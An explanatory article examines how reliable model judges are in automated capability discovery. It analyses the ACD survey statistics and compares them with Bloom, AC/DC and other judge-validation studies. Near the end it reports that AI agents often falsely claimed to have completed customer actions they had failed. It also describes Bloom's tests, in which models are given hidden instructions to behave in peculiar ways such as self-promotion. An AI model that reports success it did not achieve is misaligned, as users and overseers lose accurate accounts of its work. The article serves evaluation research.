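# How reliable are model judges when the same models propose and score the tasks?

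## How does one model set and score tasks for another?

Automated capability discovery uses language models to find out what a language model can do. One model, rather than a person, invents the tasks, another attempts them, and a program scores and stores the results. Some scores come from ordinary code, and the rest come from a model that reads each answer and decides whether it is good enough. This saves a lot of labour, but a finding such as "this model can draft a contract" may rest only on another model's judgment.

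The usual alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that people write and whose answers people check. Benchmarks are slow to build, they cover only the categories their makers thought of, and they lose their use as models approach full marks. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, proposed a system to work alongside them, which would go looking for abilities and failings that nobody had thought to test. They named it ACD, after the method. Its results can be odd. In one run GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, passed a task that asked for the rules of a new card game and failed one that asked it to add 3 to 5, double the result and take away 4. (It answered 10.)

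In ACD, the *scientist* model proposes the tasks and writes their scoring code, and the *subject* is the model being tested. If the code does not decide whether the subject's answer succeeds, the *judge* model does. The design allows one model to fill all three roles.

### The loop

The scientist writes task families, which are small Python programs that each hold a few related tasks, the instructions for each task and a scoring function. Lu and colleagues adapted the format from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In their version, each family holds exactly two tasks, and the scoring function must return 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the scoring code crashes, the answer gets a 0. The scientist also supplies a name, a description, the capability the tasks are meant to measure and a guess at how difficult they would be for a human, from 1 to 5.

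A run begins with an archive of trivial task families, such as one that asks the subject to repeat a greeting. In each generation, the scientist receives the full code of an earlier family that the subject succeeded at, along with summaries of other families in the archive (ten in the published settings). It must then propose a new family. It first reasons in writing about what to probe and whether the subject is likely to succeed, then writes the code.

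The draft goes through up to five rounds of self-reflection. ACD runs the draft tasks on the subject and shows the scientist the results. The scientist checks for syntax errors, ambiguous instructions, instructions that give away the answer, and ways for the subject to score without doing the intended task. It can also make the tasks harder or easier based on the results. ACD saves the task family only if the scientist has marked it as finished by the last round.

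The judge's scores can therefore affect a task while it is still being drafted. If the judge passes a bad answer, the scientist has reason to think the task is easy and may make it harder. If the judge rejects a good answer, the scientist may well leave the task as it is, because its instructions allow failure as long as the task is valid.

ACD then filters for novelty. It converts a description of the family into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and finds the five nearest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new family with those five and decides whether it is "interestingly new". When GPT-4o was both scientist and subject, 1,330 families out of 5,000 generations passed. The whole run cost about $450.

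During the test, the subject model reasons step by step and then writes its final answer after a fixed marker. Only the text after the marker counts. ACD scores five attempts and sets the success threshold at 60%, which on a single task means three passes out of five.

Repetition of this kind protects against some errors and not others. Suppose the subject cannot do a task, and the judge passes each of its wrong answers with probability *p*. If the judge's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least three passes in five is

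10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.2 this comes to about 0.06, so a judge that errs on one wrong answer in five would mislabel only about one such task in seventeen. But the calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is optimistic. If the subject makes the same mistake every time and the judge can't recognize it, all five attempts pass and the threshold doesn't prevent the mislabeling.

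### Two routes to a score

The scientist chooses how to score each family when it writes the scoring function. One route is a programmatic check. For the greeting task, in simplified form:

```python
def score(task, answer):
    return 1.0 if answer.strip() == task["message"] else 0.0
```

The other route is a call to the judge. For a family that asks for short stories, the function looks roughly like this:

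```python
def score(task, answer):
    criteria = ["at least 200 words",
                "clear beginning, middle and end",
                "based on the prompt"]
    passed = ask_judge(instructions(task), answer, criteria)
    return 1.0 if passed else 0.0
```

The judge, GPT-4o, sees the instructions, the subject's answer and any criteria the scientist has added. Its prompt instructs it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length. It reasons briefly and then answers Yes or No. It gets no reference answer (a correct solution to compare against) unless the scientist includes one in the criteria. Without one, the judge must in effect solve a mathematics problem itself to score the answer.

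Lu and colleagues describe the system as using code to score tasks with a single correct answer and the judge to score more open-ended ones. Their prompt to the scientist favours the judge more strongly. It presents the judge as a helper function and adds, "You should use this function unless the task is better evaluated through code." This makes the judge the default, so a scientist that does little to compare the two options will end up using it. This happens easily, as in the short-story example, where the judge checks the word count along with everything else even though a line of code can count 200 words exactly.

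Some of the tasks that ACD produced are also hard to judge strictly. Lu and colleagues sorted the 1,330 families from the GPT-4o run into 25 clusters and gave the subject's success rate in each. Four clusters, containing 168 families in total, had a rate of 100%: dialogue and social scenarios, legal interpretation and drafting, metaphors and analogies, and recipes. The lowest rates were 54.8% for advanced mathematics and 70.2% for puzzles. A judge has clear grounds for failing a wrong sum but few for failing a fluent recipe, so the success rates alone don't show whether GPT-4o is that much better at recipes than at algebra or was judged more leniently on them.

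### Who judges whom

Lu and colleagues ran three main experiments of 5,000 generations each. Llama3-8B is a small model from Meta, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a model from Anthropic.

| Scientist | Subject | Judge | Families kept | Judge is the same model as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | scientist and subject |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | GPT-4o | 1,395 | scientist |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 2,873 | subject |

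GPT-4o judged all three pairings of scientist and subject. In two of them it graded its own answers, and in the third it graded answers to tasks it had written. Comparing the pairings can't isolate the judge's influence, because the tasks change whenever the scientist or the subject does. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote far more abstract tasks, such as quantum-inspired models of language and systems based on synaesthesia, and Lu and colleagues concede that such tasks are extremely hard to score definitively.

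They also gave Llama3-8B all 1,330 task families from the GPT-4o run, with the same instructions and scoring functions. Llama3-8B did much worse than GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning, but the gap was narrower in imaginative writing. This may be because small models write stories nearly as well as large ones, or because the judge cannot tell better stories from worse ones. On the tasks that the judge scored, it was also the same model as one of the two being compared.

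GPT-4o is an old model by now, but no later version of ACD seems to have replaced it as judge. In the code that Lu and colleagues released, GPT-4o is the default judge "for consistency", and users have to edit a helper file to change it. In *Jeff Clune CV*, which has entries from 2026, Clune lists ACD only as a 2025 workshop paper.

### What a verdict does, and what a wrong one costs

ACD logs a family as a "discovered capability" if the subject consistently succeeds and as a "failure mode" if it consistently fails. The verdict becomes part of the text from which ACD computes the family's embedding, and the novelty filter may take it into account, so two similar families can look more different because the subject passed one and failed the other. A family that the subject passes can also serve as the worked example that the scientist sees in later generations. A wrong verdict can therefore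 influence which tasks come next.

To produce the final report, ACD passes the clusters, the subject's answers and the automated scores to the scientist, which picks out surprising cases, comments on each cluster and writes an overall summary. The report on GPT-4o lists legal reasoning as a strength and advanced mathematics as a weakness. This matches the order of the success rates, as expected, since the scientist was given those rates. Lu and colleagues recommend some manual review of the examples and present ACD as an addition to existing safety tests.

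A judge makes a *false success* error when it judges a failed answer a success, and a *false failure* error when it judges a successful answer a failure. How much harm each error does depends on what the task is for.

A task might ask whether a model can find a way to break into a piece of software. After a false failure, a dangerous ability is recorded as absent. The developer may then release the model without safeguards against that ability, and has little reason to test for it again. A false success is a false alarm, and someone loses some time trying to reproduce a break-in that doesn't work. False alarms do more harm if they are common, because people stop following them up.

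For abilities that users rely on, a false success is instead the more harmful error. If a model misreads contracts and the judge passes its readings, the evaluation records a hazard as a strength, while a false failure only makes the model look worse than it is. An auditor therefore needs to know the two error rates separately. Human graders in a survey by Lu and colleagues found slightly more false successes than false failures, an imbalance that is less harmful when the task is the break-in than when it is reading contracts.

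### Later systems with the same structure

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, for example going along with a user's delusions. One stage of the tool works out what the description covers, the next invents scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, and a third plays them through, with a model simulating the user and the results of any software tools. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. These scores are the judge's opinion, since behaviour of this sort has no answer key. The main figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so a judge's error matters most when it moves a transcript across that threshold. Each stage can use a different model; for published benchmarks on 16 models,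 Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the evaluator.

AC/DC, a direct extension of ACD, relies much more on code. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, built it to create new models by merging existing ones and keeping those that solve different tasks from the rest. The scientist model writes each task as a question and an answer with a Python scoring function. It then attempts the task itself, and the system runs the function to expose faults. A judge model decides whether a task is new and removes merged models that produce gibberish. Dai and colleagues also discard any task that no model in the population can solve. This removes tasks with a wrong answer key, unless a model makes the same error, but it also removes sound tasks that are too hard.

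*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes *Active learning for Capability Evaluation* (ACE), a method that reduces the amount of testing needed. A language model breaks a subject area down into capabilities and writes tasks for each. ACE places the capabilities in a space where related ones are close together, then uses the scores it has so far to estimate the performance of the model being tested as a function over that space. It uses this estimate to choose the most informative capability to test next. However, each score matters more than it does in ACD, because a wrong score for one capability can also distort the estimates for untested capabilities near it.

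## How closely do model judges agree with human graders?

Lu and colleagues compared ACD's verdicts with those of human graders and reported an F1 score of 0.86, which they call quite high. But a judge that passed every answer would have scored 0.88 on the same tasks. The survey therefore gives little evidence that GPT-4o could tell good answers from bad ones, although the human graders may have made some of the errors. Studies of other judges have found much closer agreement, including one in which GPT-4o also graded its own answers.

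### The ACD survey

Lu and colleagues recruited people with experience of chatbots through CloudResearch, an online survey platform. All the tasks came from the run in which GPT-4o was scientist, subject and judge. For each task, participants saw a short description, the capability under test, the exact instructions and GPT-4o's final answer. They said whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description, rated the task's difficulty on a five-point scale, and said whether the model had completed the task and whether the result surprised them. Participants did not see the judge's verdict, so it could not influence their answers.

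Participants had up to two minutes per task and earned $0.25 for each. Their pay averaged $15.79 an hour, or about 57 seconds per task. That is enough time to read a recipe and see that it looks right, but not to check a proof or a contract. The survey cost $329.25 including fees, which covers at most 1,317 ratings. The archive has 1,330 families with two tasks each, so more than half the tasks went unrated. Lu and colleagues do not report how often two participants agreed on the same task, so there is no measure of how reliable the human verdicts were.

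Participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. This is better evidence that the tasks were clearly worded than that they were sound. Someone can see within a minute that a logic puzzle's instructions are clear and still miss that two of its clues contradict each other. Participants could also answer "Unsure", both to this question and when asked whether the model had succeeded, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how they counted those answers.

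Lu and colleagues give the verdicts on the answers as shares of all the surveyed tasks (the shares add up to 100.1% because of rounding):

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: success** | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| **Human: failure** | 17.0% | 4.5% |

They describe the judge's positive bias as slight, which understates it, since false successes outnumber false failures by more than two and a half to one. They also attribute the verdicts sometimes to "automated scoring" and sometimes to the "automated judge", so some verdicts may come from scoring code and not from GPT-4o.

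### What an F1 of 0.86 shows

F1 combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of the judge's successes that humans also called successes, which here is 72.2 / (72.2 + 17.0) = 0.81. *Recall* is the share of the humans' successes that the judge also passed, or 72.2 / (72.2 + 6.4) = 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.86

F1 leaves out the 4.5% of tasks that the judge and the human both called failures. Lu and colleagues note that researchers typically prefer F1 to plain accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. That makes sense if F1 is computed for the rare class. In this survey it is computed for the common class, successes, so a judge can get most of its F1 by agreeing with the human on the successful tasks.

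Consider a judge that always says "success". Its recall is 1, because it never rejects a good answer. Its precision is *h*, the share of all answers that humans mark as successes. So

F1 = 2*h* / (1 + *h*)

The table shows that participants passed 78.5% of the surveyed answers, so a judge that always said "success" would agree with them on 78.5% of tasks and get an F1 of 0.88. GPT-4o agreed with them on 76.7% and got 0.86. That gap is small enough to be chance in a survey of this size, so the figures don't show that GPT-4o did worse than the constant judge, but it did not do measurably better either. Lu and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures. The constant judge's F1 depends on the pass rate. It would be 0.86 at a pass rate of 75% and 0.93 at 87.57%, the overall success rate in ACD's own report on GPT-4o, which comes from automated scores for the whole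 archive.

Agreement is worse on failures. With failure as the positive class, F1 is 0.28. The judge passed 79% of the answers that participants failed, and participants passed 59% of the answers that the judge failed. These disagreements matter especially for ACD because finding unexpected failures is half of its purpose.

A common way to allow for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

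Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate, and *p*ₑ is the agreement rate expected if the judge and the human each passed their usual share of answers but decided independently. The judge passed 89.1% of the answers and participants passed 78.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.891 × 0.785 + 0.109 × 0.215, or about 0.72. Kappa is 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa tends to be low when one verdict dominates, even for a decent judge, so a second measure that does not depend on the mix of verdicts is useful. The judge passed 92% of the answers that humans passed and failed 21% of those that humans failed. These rates average 56%, compared with 50% for always answering "success" or tossing a coin.

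### Judge error or grader error?

These calculations assume the participants graded correctly, which they may not have. If they were always right, GPT-4o passed 79% of the bad answers. If GPT-4o was always right, the participants passed 59% of the bad answers and rejected 19% of the good ones. At least one of them graded badly, and most likely both made many mistakes.

ACD's other results suggest that the judge was more lenient on some kinds of task than on others. If it had passed 79% of the answers that participants failed on every kind of task, it would have reported a success rate of at least 79% on each, however weak the subject model. But GPT-4o's reported rate was below 60% in advanced mathematics and about 70% in puzzles. Perhaps the judge or the scoring code caught failures much more often in those clusters, or perhaps the participants failed some answers that were right. Breaking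 down the survey by cluster would help show which explanation is correct.

A model judge and a human grader can also both accept a wrong answer if it is fluent enough. Lu and colleagues print a list of successes from the tasks written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, and one of these tasks asks for a sentence in Lojban, a constructed language. The answer printed below it discusses Ithkuil, a different constructed language, and gives a sentence in that. The answer may belong to the family's other task, in which case the error is in the printing and not in the judging. But the mismatch went uncorrected in a hand-picked list of examples, and survey participants, who had about a minute per task, could have missed similar errors.

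F1 was reasonably high for the four easier levels of difficulty and fell on tasks that participants rated "Very Difficult". This fall is only weak evidence that the judge is worse on hard tasks. The survey form defined "Very Difficult" tasks as needing highly specialized knowledge or complex reasoning, and a lay grader in a hurry is most likely to be wrong on those tasks. F1 also falls when successes become rarer, even if the judge is no worse. For a judge that labels every task a success, F1 drops from 0.89 to 0.75 as the success rate *h* goes from 0.8 to 0.6. Finding out whether a model can grade work beyond its own ability requires tests with known answers.

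The survey also covered only GPT-4o judging GPT-4o, not the tasks that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote or the run with Llama3-8B as subject. A weaker subject fails more often, so a judge that has trouble recognizing failures would misgrade more of its answers. This gap also matters for AC/DC, because Dai and colleagues based its prompts on ACD's and kept the optional call to a GPT-4-based judge.

### The 2023 comparison with human preferences

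Lu and colleagues took the idea of a model as judge from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which reported the first well-known figures on how often such a judge agrees with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and asked human graders and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two answers was better. The 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 85% of cases, while the humans agreed with one another in 81%.

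On those numbers, GPT-4 was at least as good as a second human grader. But the 85% excludes ties, including cases in which GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removes about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans, leaving 859 of 1,343. With ties included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans. Random choice would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. A kappa-style correction for chance turns 85% into 0.70 and 66% into 0.49, both far above the 0.16 for ACD.

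Agreement also depended heavily on which models were compared. It was around 70% for pairs of models that won about equally often and rose to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. A researcher could raise the overall agreement rate just by including a very weak model.

More importantly for ACD, choosing the better of two answers differs from deciding whether one answer succeeds. A judge and a human can agree on which of two wrong answers to a sum is clearer without either noticing that it is wrong. ACD's judge sees only one answer and must decide whether it is good enough to count as a success. The 2023 result therefore supports using a model to rank chatbots by human preference, but not to give ACD's yes-or-no verdicts.

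### A judge with the correct answer in hand

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It tested models on South Korean fire-safety regulations, using 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency and the agency's official replies. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the question and official reply, and scored it 1 if it was factually correct and sufficiently complete, or 0 if not. To check the judge, two of the researchers independently graded answers that GPT-4o had written, using the official replies and the relevant legal documents. The two researchers agreed closely with each other (kappa = 0.88).

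Judge and human both called 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect, which makes an agreement rate of 88.3%. False failures made up 10.8% and false successes only 0.9%. The derived measures can stand beside those for ACD, because GPT-4o was judge and subject in both studies:

| | Lu and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 77% | 88% |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.99 |
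| Recall | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| F1 if the judge always says "success" | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Share of failed answers that the judge passed | 79% | 3% |

The two F1 scores, 0.86 and 0.91, are similar even though the studies differed widely in how many of the answers rejected by humans the judge also caught. The last two rows show that it caught nearly all of them in the legal study but only about one in five in ACD.

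The reference answers may not explain the whole difference, because the studies differed in other ways too. Chae and colleagues' graders had the official reply to check against, whereas ACD's participants had no reference. The legal questions came from real people asking about real buildings, while GPT-4o made up ACD's. A shared reference also makes the judge and human more likely to agree, whether or not the reference is right. If an official reply were mistaken, both would probably mark a correct answer wrong, and this would count as agreement.

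GPT-4o also erred in opposite directions in the two studies. It was lenient in ACD and strict in the legal study, where it rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted. Chae and colleagues looked at examples and found that this happened mostly when the official reply was short. The judge treated that reply as the complete answer and marked down answers that were more specific. The few answers it wrongly accepted were generic and lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. An auditor therefore cannot measure a judge's leniency once and apply the same correction everywhere, because the direction of error can change with the grading instructions.

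### Judges of behaviour

Bloom's judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for a particular behaviour and has no official replies to draw on. Gupta and colleagues hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75.

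The match with ACD's 0.86 is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. A Spearman correlation compares the order in which the judge and human rank the transcripts, with 1 meaning identical order. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could still get a perfect correlation, but it would inflate Bloom's main figure, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

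Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared the scores in three bands: low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most consistently in the low and high bands, which is reassuring for a measure that uses a threshold. The researchers found no systematic error in the few transcripts that one side scored low and the other high. Some of these were full of technical jargon, and others showed borderline behaviour that one could reasonably interpret either way.

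This is better evidence than ACD's survey in one respect, since the people who labelled the transcripts knew what they were looking for. But the 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, so there are only three or four for each, and the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues also refined the judge's prompts while developing Bloom, in response to mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those two models. Anyone who uses Bloom with a different judge, or for a behaviour outside the 12, would need to check its agreement with human graders again.

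Judges also scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores hardly ever changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. Such consistency is useful for comparing models, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

Another of their tests uses almost no human labels. The researchers gave a model a hidden instruction to behave in a peculiar way, such as promoting itself, so they already knew that Bloom should score it higher than the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two for nine of ten peculiarities. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The weakness of the test is that the planted behaviours were probably easier to spot than the borderline cases on which graders disagree.

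### How well do humans agree with each other?

A judge's agreement with one person means little unless we know how well two people agree on the same answers. ACD's survey lacks this comparison, but several 2026 validations include it, and in two of them the judge's results were very different.

*Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that improve without further training, used a judge to label traces (records of what an agent did on a website). Two people labelled 200 traces and agreed on 195 (97.5%, kappa 0.95). After the researchers dropped the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, the judge matched the humans on 183 of the remaining 194 (94.3%, kappa 0.89). The sample contained equal numbers of each of the judge's two labels, so a judge that always gave the same label could not have scored well.

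Agreement varied by site. The judge matched every human label on the shopping and Reddit sites, but only 84.6% on the map site, where kappa was 0.69. With 40 traces per site, that is only about six disagreements. But a discovery system covers a much wider range of tasks than a few websites do, so its overall agreement rate could hide much larger differences between clusters.

*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, found weaker agreement. Two of its developers scored 48 samples using the same scoring guide and evidence as the judge, a model called MiniMax-M2.7. They did not know the judge's score, each other's score or which model had produced the work. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other in 97.9% of cases, but the judge came within 0.25 of their average in only 68.8%. The developers' close agreement shows that the work can be graded consistently, so the gap is mainly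 due to the judge. They conclude that the judge is useful for grading at scale but cannot replace human judgment.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of whether a conversational agent followed its standing instructions, set its standard for accepting a model judge before any scores were seen. The audit covered 17,930 turns of conversation, too many to label by hand, so two people coded 200 of them. A model could label a given feature of the conversations only if its agreement with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the two people's agreement with each other. On one feature, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the key considerably more than the two people agreed with each other. Two different models then labelled all the turns, and their kappas with each other ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 on the features they shared. Readers can't apply this rule to ACD's judge, because Lu and colleagues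 published no figure for agreement between participants.

### What the graders get to see

The way researchers question human graders can also raise agreement. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) automatically generates tasks for agents with add-on skills, and a model judges the results. Four senior language-processing researchers checked 100 tasks and gave them average ratings above 2.98 out of 3 for fluency, coherence and completeness. They also saw the judge's scores and explanations and rated how consistent these were with the task and the output, giving an average of 2.86 out of 3.

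That test is much easier to pass than a blind one. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by showing human graders GPT-4's judgment whenever it differed from their own and asking whether it was reasonable. The graders said yes in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their choice. Some graders may have been correcting a mistake of their own. But we can't distinguish persuasion from correction when graders see the verdict first, so the 2.86 is best read as a rating of how plausible the judge's explanations were.

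Blind graders may still depend on the model if they use a rubric it wrote. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), a model invents tasks with many steps and writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each open-ended step. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then scores the answers, an arrangement close to ACD's. Three human annotators rescored 200 steps in each of three areas, including creative writing, and the researchers report that the judge's scores closely tracked theirs. However, the annotators used the same rubrics as the judge. If a rubric rewarded the wrong thing or omitted a condition the task needed, humans and judge would both follow it and agree. This check shows whether the judge applies the rubric as a person would. Testing the rubric itself would require graders who see only the task and the answer, as ACD's participants did, but who have the time and expertise to work out what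 a correct answer looks like.

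## Where do false reports of success and failure come from?

A wrong verdict in ACD can occur because the judge reasons badly about an answer or because it wasn't shown information it needed. The task may also have no clear right answer, or the scoring code may reject a good one. Even if errors are rare across the whole archive, they can be common among the few results that people read about.

| Source of error | How a bad answer passes | How a good answer fails |
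|---|---|---|
| The judge's reasoning | The judge accepts a partial or merely confident answer | The judge adds requirements that the task did not set |
| What the judge sees | The evidence of the error lies outside the text it reads | The working or facts that support the answer are missing |
| The task itself | Conflicting conditions make a wrong answer look right | The instructions allow two readings and the scorer accepts one |
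| The scoring code | A loose comparison accepts a near miss | A strict comparison rejects another notation, or the code crashes |
| Selection for the report | Surprising successes include many false ones | Surprising failures include many false ones |

These sources overlap, and a published verdict rarely comes with enough detail to tell them apart. Four examples from ACD show the difficulty.

### Two correct answers that failed

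Lu and colleagues print two cases in which GPT-4o answered correctly and ACD recorded a failure. One task asked for the volume of a frustum (a cone with its tip cut off) with a height of 10 and radii of 5 and 3. The formula gives

*V* = (π*h*/3)(*R*² + *Rr* + *r*²) = (10π/3)(25 + 15 + 9) = 490π/3

and GPT-4o answered 490π/3 cubic units. The other task asked for the solutions of 2*x*² + 3*x* − 5 = 0. The left side factors into (*x* − 1)(2*x* + 5), so *x* is 1 or −2.5, and GPT-4o answered "1, -2.5".

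Lu and colleagues explain that such errors can come from fragile parsing of the subject's answers. That would account for the error on the quadratic. The task asked for every solution in plain text, and the answer gave them that way. But code that compares the answer with "x = 1, x = -2.5", or with the same roots in reverse order, would reject it. Code that tries to convert the whole answer into one number would crash, and ACD scores a crash as 0.

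However, Lu and colleagues also label both verdicts as the LLM judge's, and a model can read "1, -2.5" without any parsing. If the label is right, either GPT-4o checked the roots incorrectly or the scientist put a wrong answer in the judge's criteria. The cause is unclear because the printed example includes neither the scoring code nor the judge's reasoning.

The frustum task required a detailed solution with all the steps. GPT-4o probably wrote those steps while reasoning, but the scorer receives only the text after the marker "Answer:", so the judge saw a request for full working followed by a single number. The judge may therefore have reasoned well and still failed the answer because it showed no working.

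The verdict can also be defended, because ACD's instructions state that only the text after "Answer:" counts and that this text must meet the task's other requirements. GPT-4o broke that instruction by not repeating its working after the marker. But this was a failure to follow a format, and someone who reads the archive will conclude that GPT-4o can't calculate the volume of a frustum, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record the reason for a failure.

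Both examples are false failures, although false successes were more than twice as common in the survey. Lu and colleagues print no case they recognized as a false success.

As in these two examples, scoring code that people write for mathematics tends to err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys the programs that check answers when developers train models by rewarding correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, and most of the correct ones differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation. The same audit found one checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct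 number was 10,000 or more, probably because it allowed a small relative error. ACD's scoring functions are unlikely to be better, since a model writes each of them for just two tasks.

### A surprising success and a puzzling failure

Lu and colleagues show two more of GPT-4o's results side by side in the main text of their paper, and their verdicts on both are doubtful. They call one a surprising success at spatial reasoning and the other a puzzling failure to follow basic instructions.

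The spatial task is to identify a solid from descriptions of three flat views. The front view is a triangle, 3 units high, on top of a square base that measures "4 units on each side". The side view is a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall including the triangle. The top view is a square with 4-unit sides.

On this reading, the front view is a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, so it is 7 units tall, while the side view is 5 units tall. A solid has the same height from the front and the side, so no solid fits all the views, and the task is ill-posed.

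More charitably, "4 units on each side" could describe the base as seen from above. The front view then doesn't give the height of the base, but the side view shows it is 5 − 3 = 2 units. The solid would then be a 4 by 4 by 2 block with a pyramid on top.

GPT-4o described a square pyramid that stands flat on a plane and rises 3 units to its apex, but did not mention a block. A pyramid on its own looks like a plain triangle from the front and from the side, so it matches neither view. The longer version of the answer in the paper's appendix also wrongly gives each triangular face a height of 3 units. The faces slope, so their height is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6.

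A lenient judge could keep the original verdict, but even then the answer is passable at best, and it is hard to see what is surprisingly good about it. GPT-4o also wrote that the object is 5 units tall "including the base", which leaves two units for something under the pyramid. A judge might take this as a loose mention of the block, and the task only asked for a description.

The other task starts from the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." The subject must reverse the order of the words, capitalize the first letter of each word, and replace 'dog' with 'cat'. GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", and Lu and colleagues concluded that it had missed the last step. A literal program for the three steps is short:

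```python
words = "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.".split()
text = " ".join(w[0].upper() + w[1:] for w in reversed(words))
text = text.replace("dog", "cat")
```

The result is exactly GPT-4o's answer. The second step turns "dog" into "Dog", so the third step, which is case-sensitive, finds nothing to replace.

The verdict of failure is right on the everyday reading. Someone who asks for a dog to become a cat wants a cat in the result, and most people would write "Cat. Lazy The Over...". But the instruction puts a lower-case 'dog' in quotation marks, which favours the literal reading, where the capitalized "Dog" stays. GPT-4o may have matched that answer only because it skipped the third step, but its reasoning isn't printed, so we can't tell. An answer with "cat." in lower case is also defensible, because the replacement comes after the capitalizing. Since three different outputs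 are defensible, the task can't show that GPT-4o is unable to follow simple instructions.

Other showcased failures are real. GPT-4o got 10 instead of 12 in the arithmetic task, and Llama3-8B's attempt to rotate a 3-by-3 grid is wrong under any interpretation.

Another example may rest on a mix-up in the records. Claude Sonnet 3.5, as scientist, asked for a cipher that replaces letters with colour words, but the printed answer uses animals. Lu and colleagues present this as GPT-4o ignoring the request. However, the answer is a correct animal cipher, and all 16 letters of the coded message follow its key. Two answers reported as successes in the same run also seem to belong to different prompts. One is the Lojban answer that discusses Ithkuil. The other should describe a language for the Resonants, who live in dark water, but describes one for the Chromavores, who live on a gaseous planet.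 GPT-4o is very unlikely to have got the gaseous planet from a prompt about water.

Each task family holds two tasks, so the most likely explanation is that these answers were paired with the other task's instructions. The animal cipher may be an exception, because it encodes the same message as the colour task. Unless both tasks used that message, GPT-4o may really have changed the theme. The verdicts may all be right if the mix-up happened only when the examples were printed, but if it happened before scoring, the judge rejected a correct cipher and accepted two answers to the wrong questions.

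### Errors in the judge's reasoning

In the spatial example, the judge seems to have accepted part of a solution as the whole. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares the explanations that recent models gave for wrong verdicts with those of human graders, and finds that this fault, which it calls partial satisfaction, is one of two main ones. It leads to false successes. The other, requirement expansion, leads to false failures because the judge requires something the criteria do not contain, such as a specific wording.

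Models tend to make different kinds of errors. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. The models' overall scores were similar, so replacing one good judge with another can shift the errors from false reports of failure to false reports of success, or the reverse, without changing their number much.

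Judges also give too much credit to confidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 records of AI agents handling simulated customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A database showed whether each agent had done what the customer asked. In 616 of the 1,730 failed attempts, the agent ended by saying it had completed the action.

Advani asked five judge models to distinguish such cases from real successes and measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. No judge reached 0.65 under any prompt, and GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.55.

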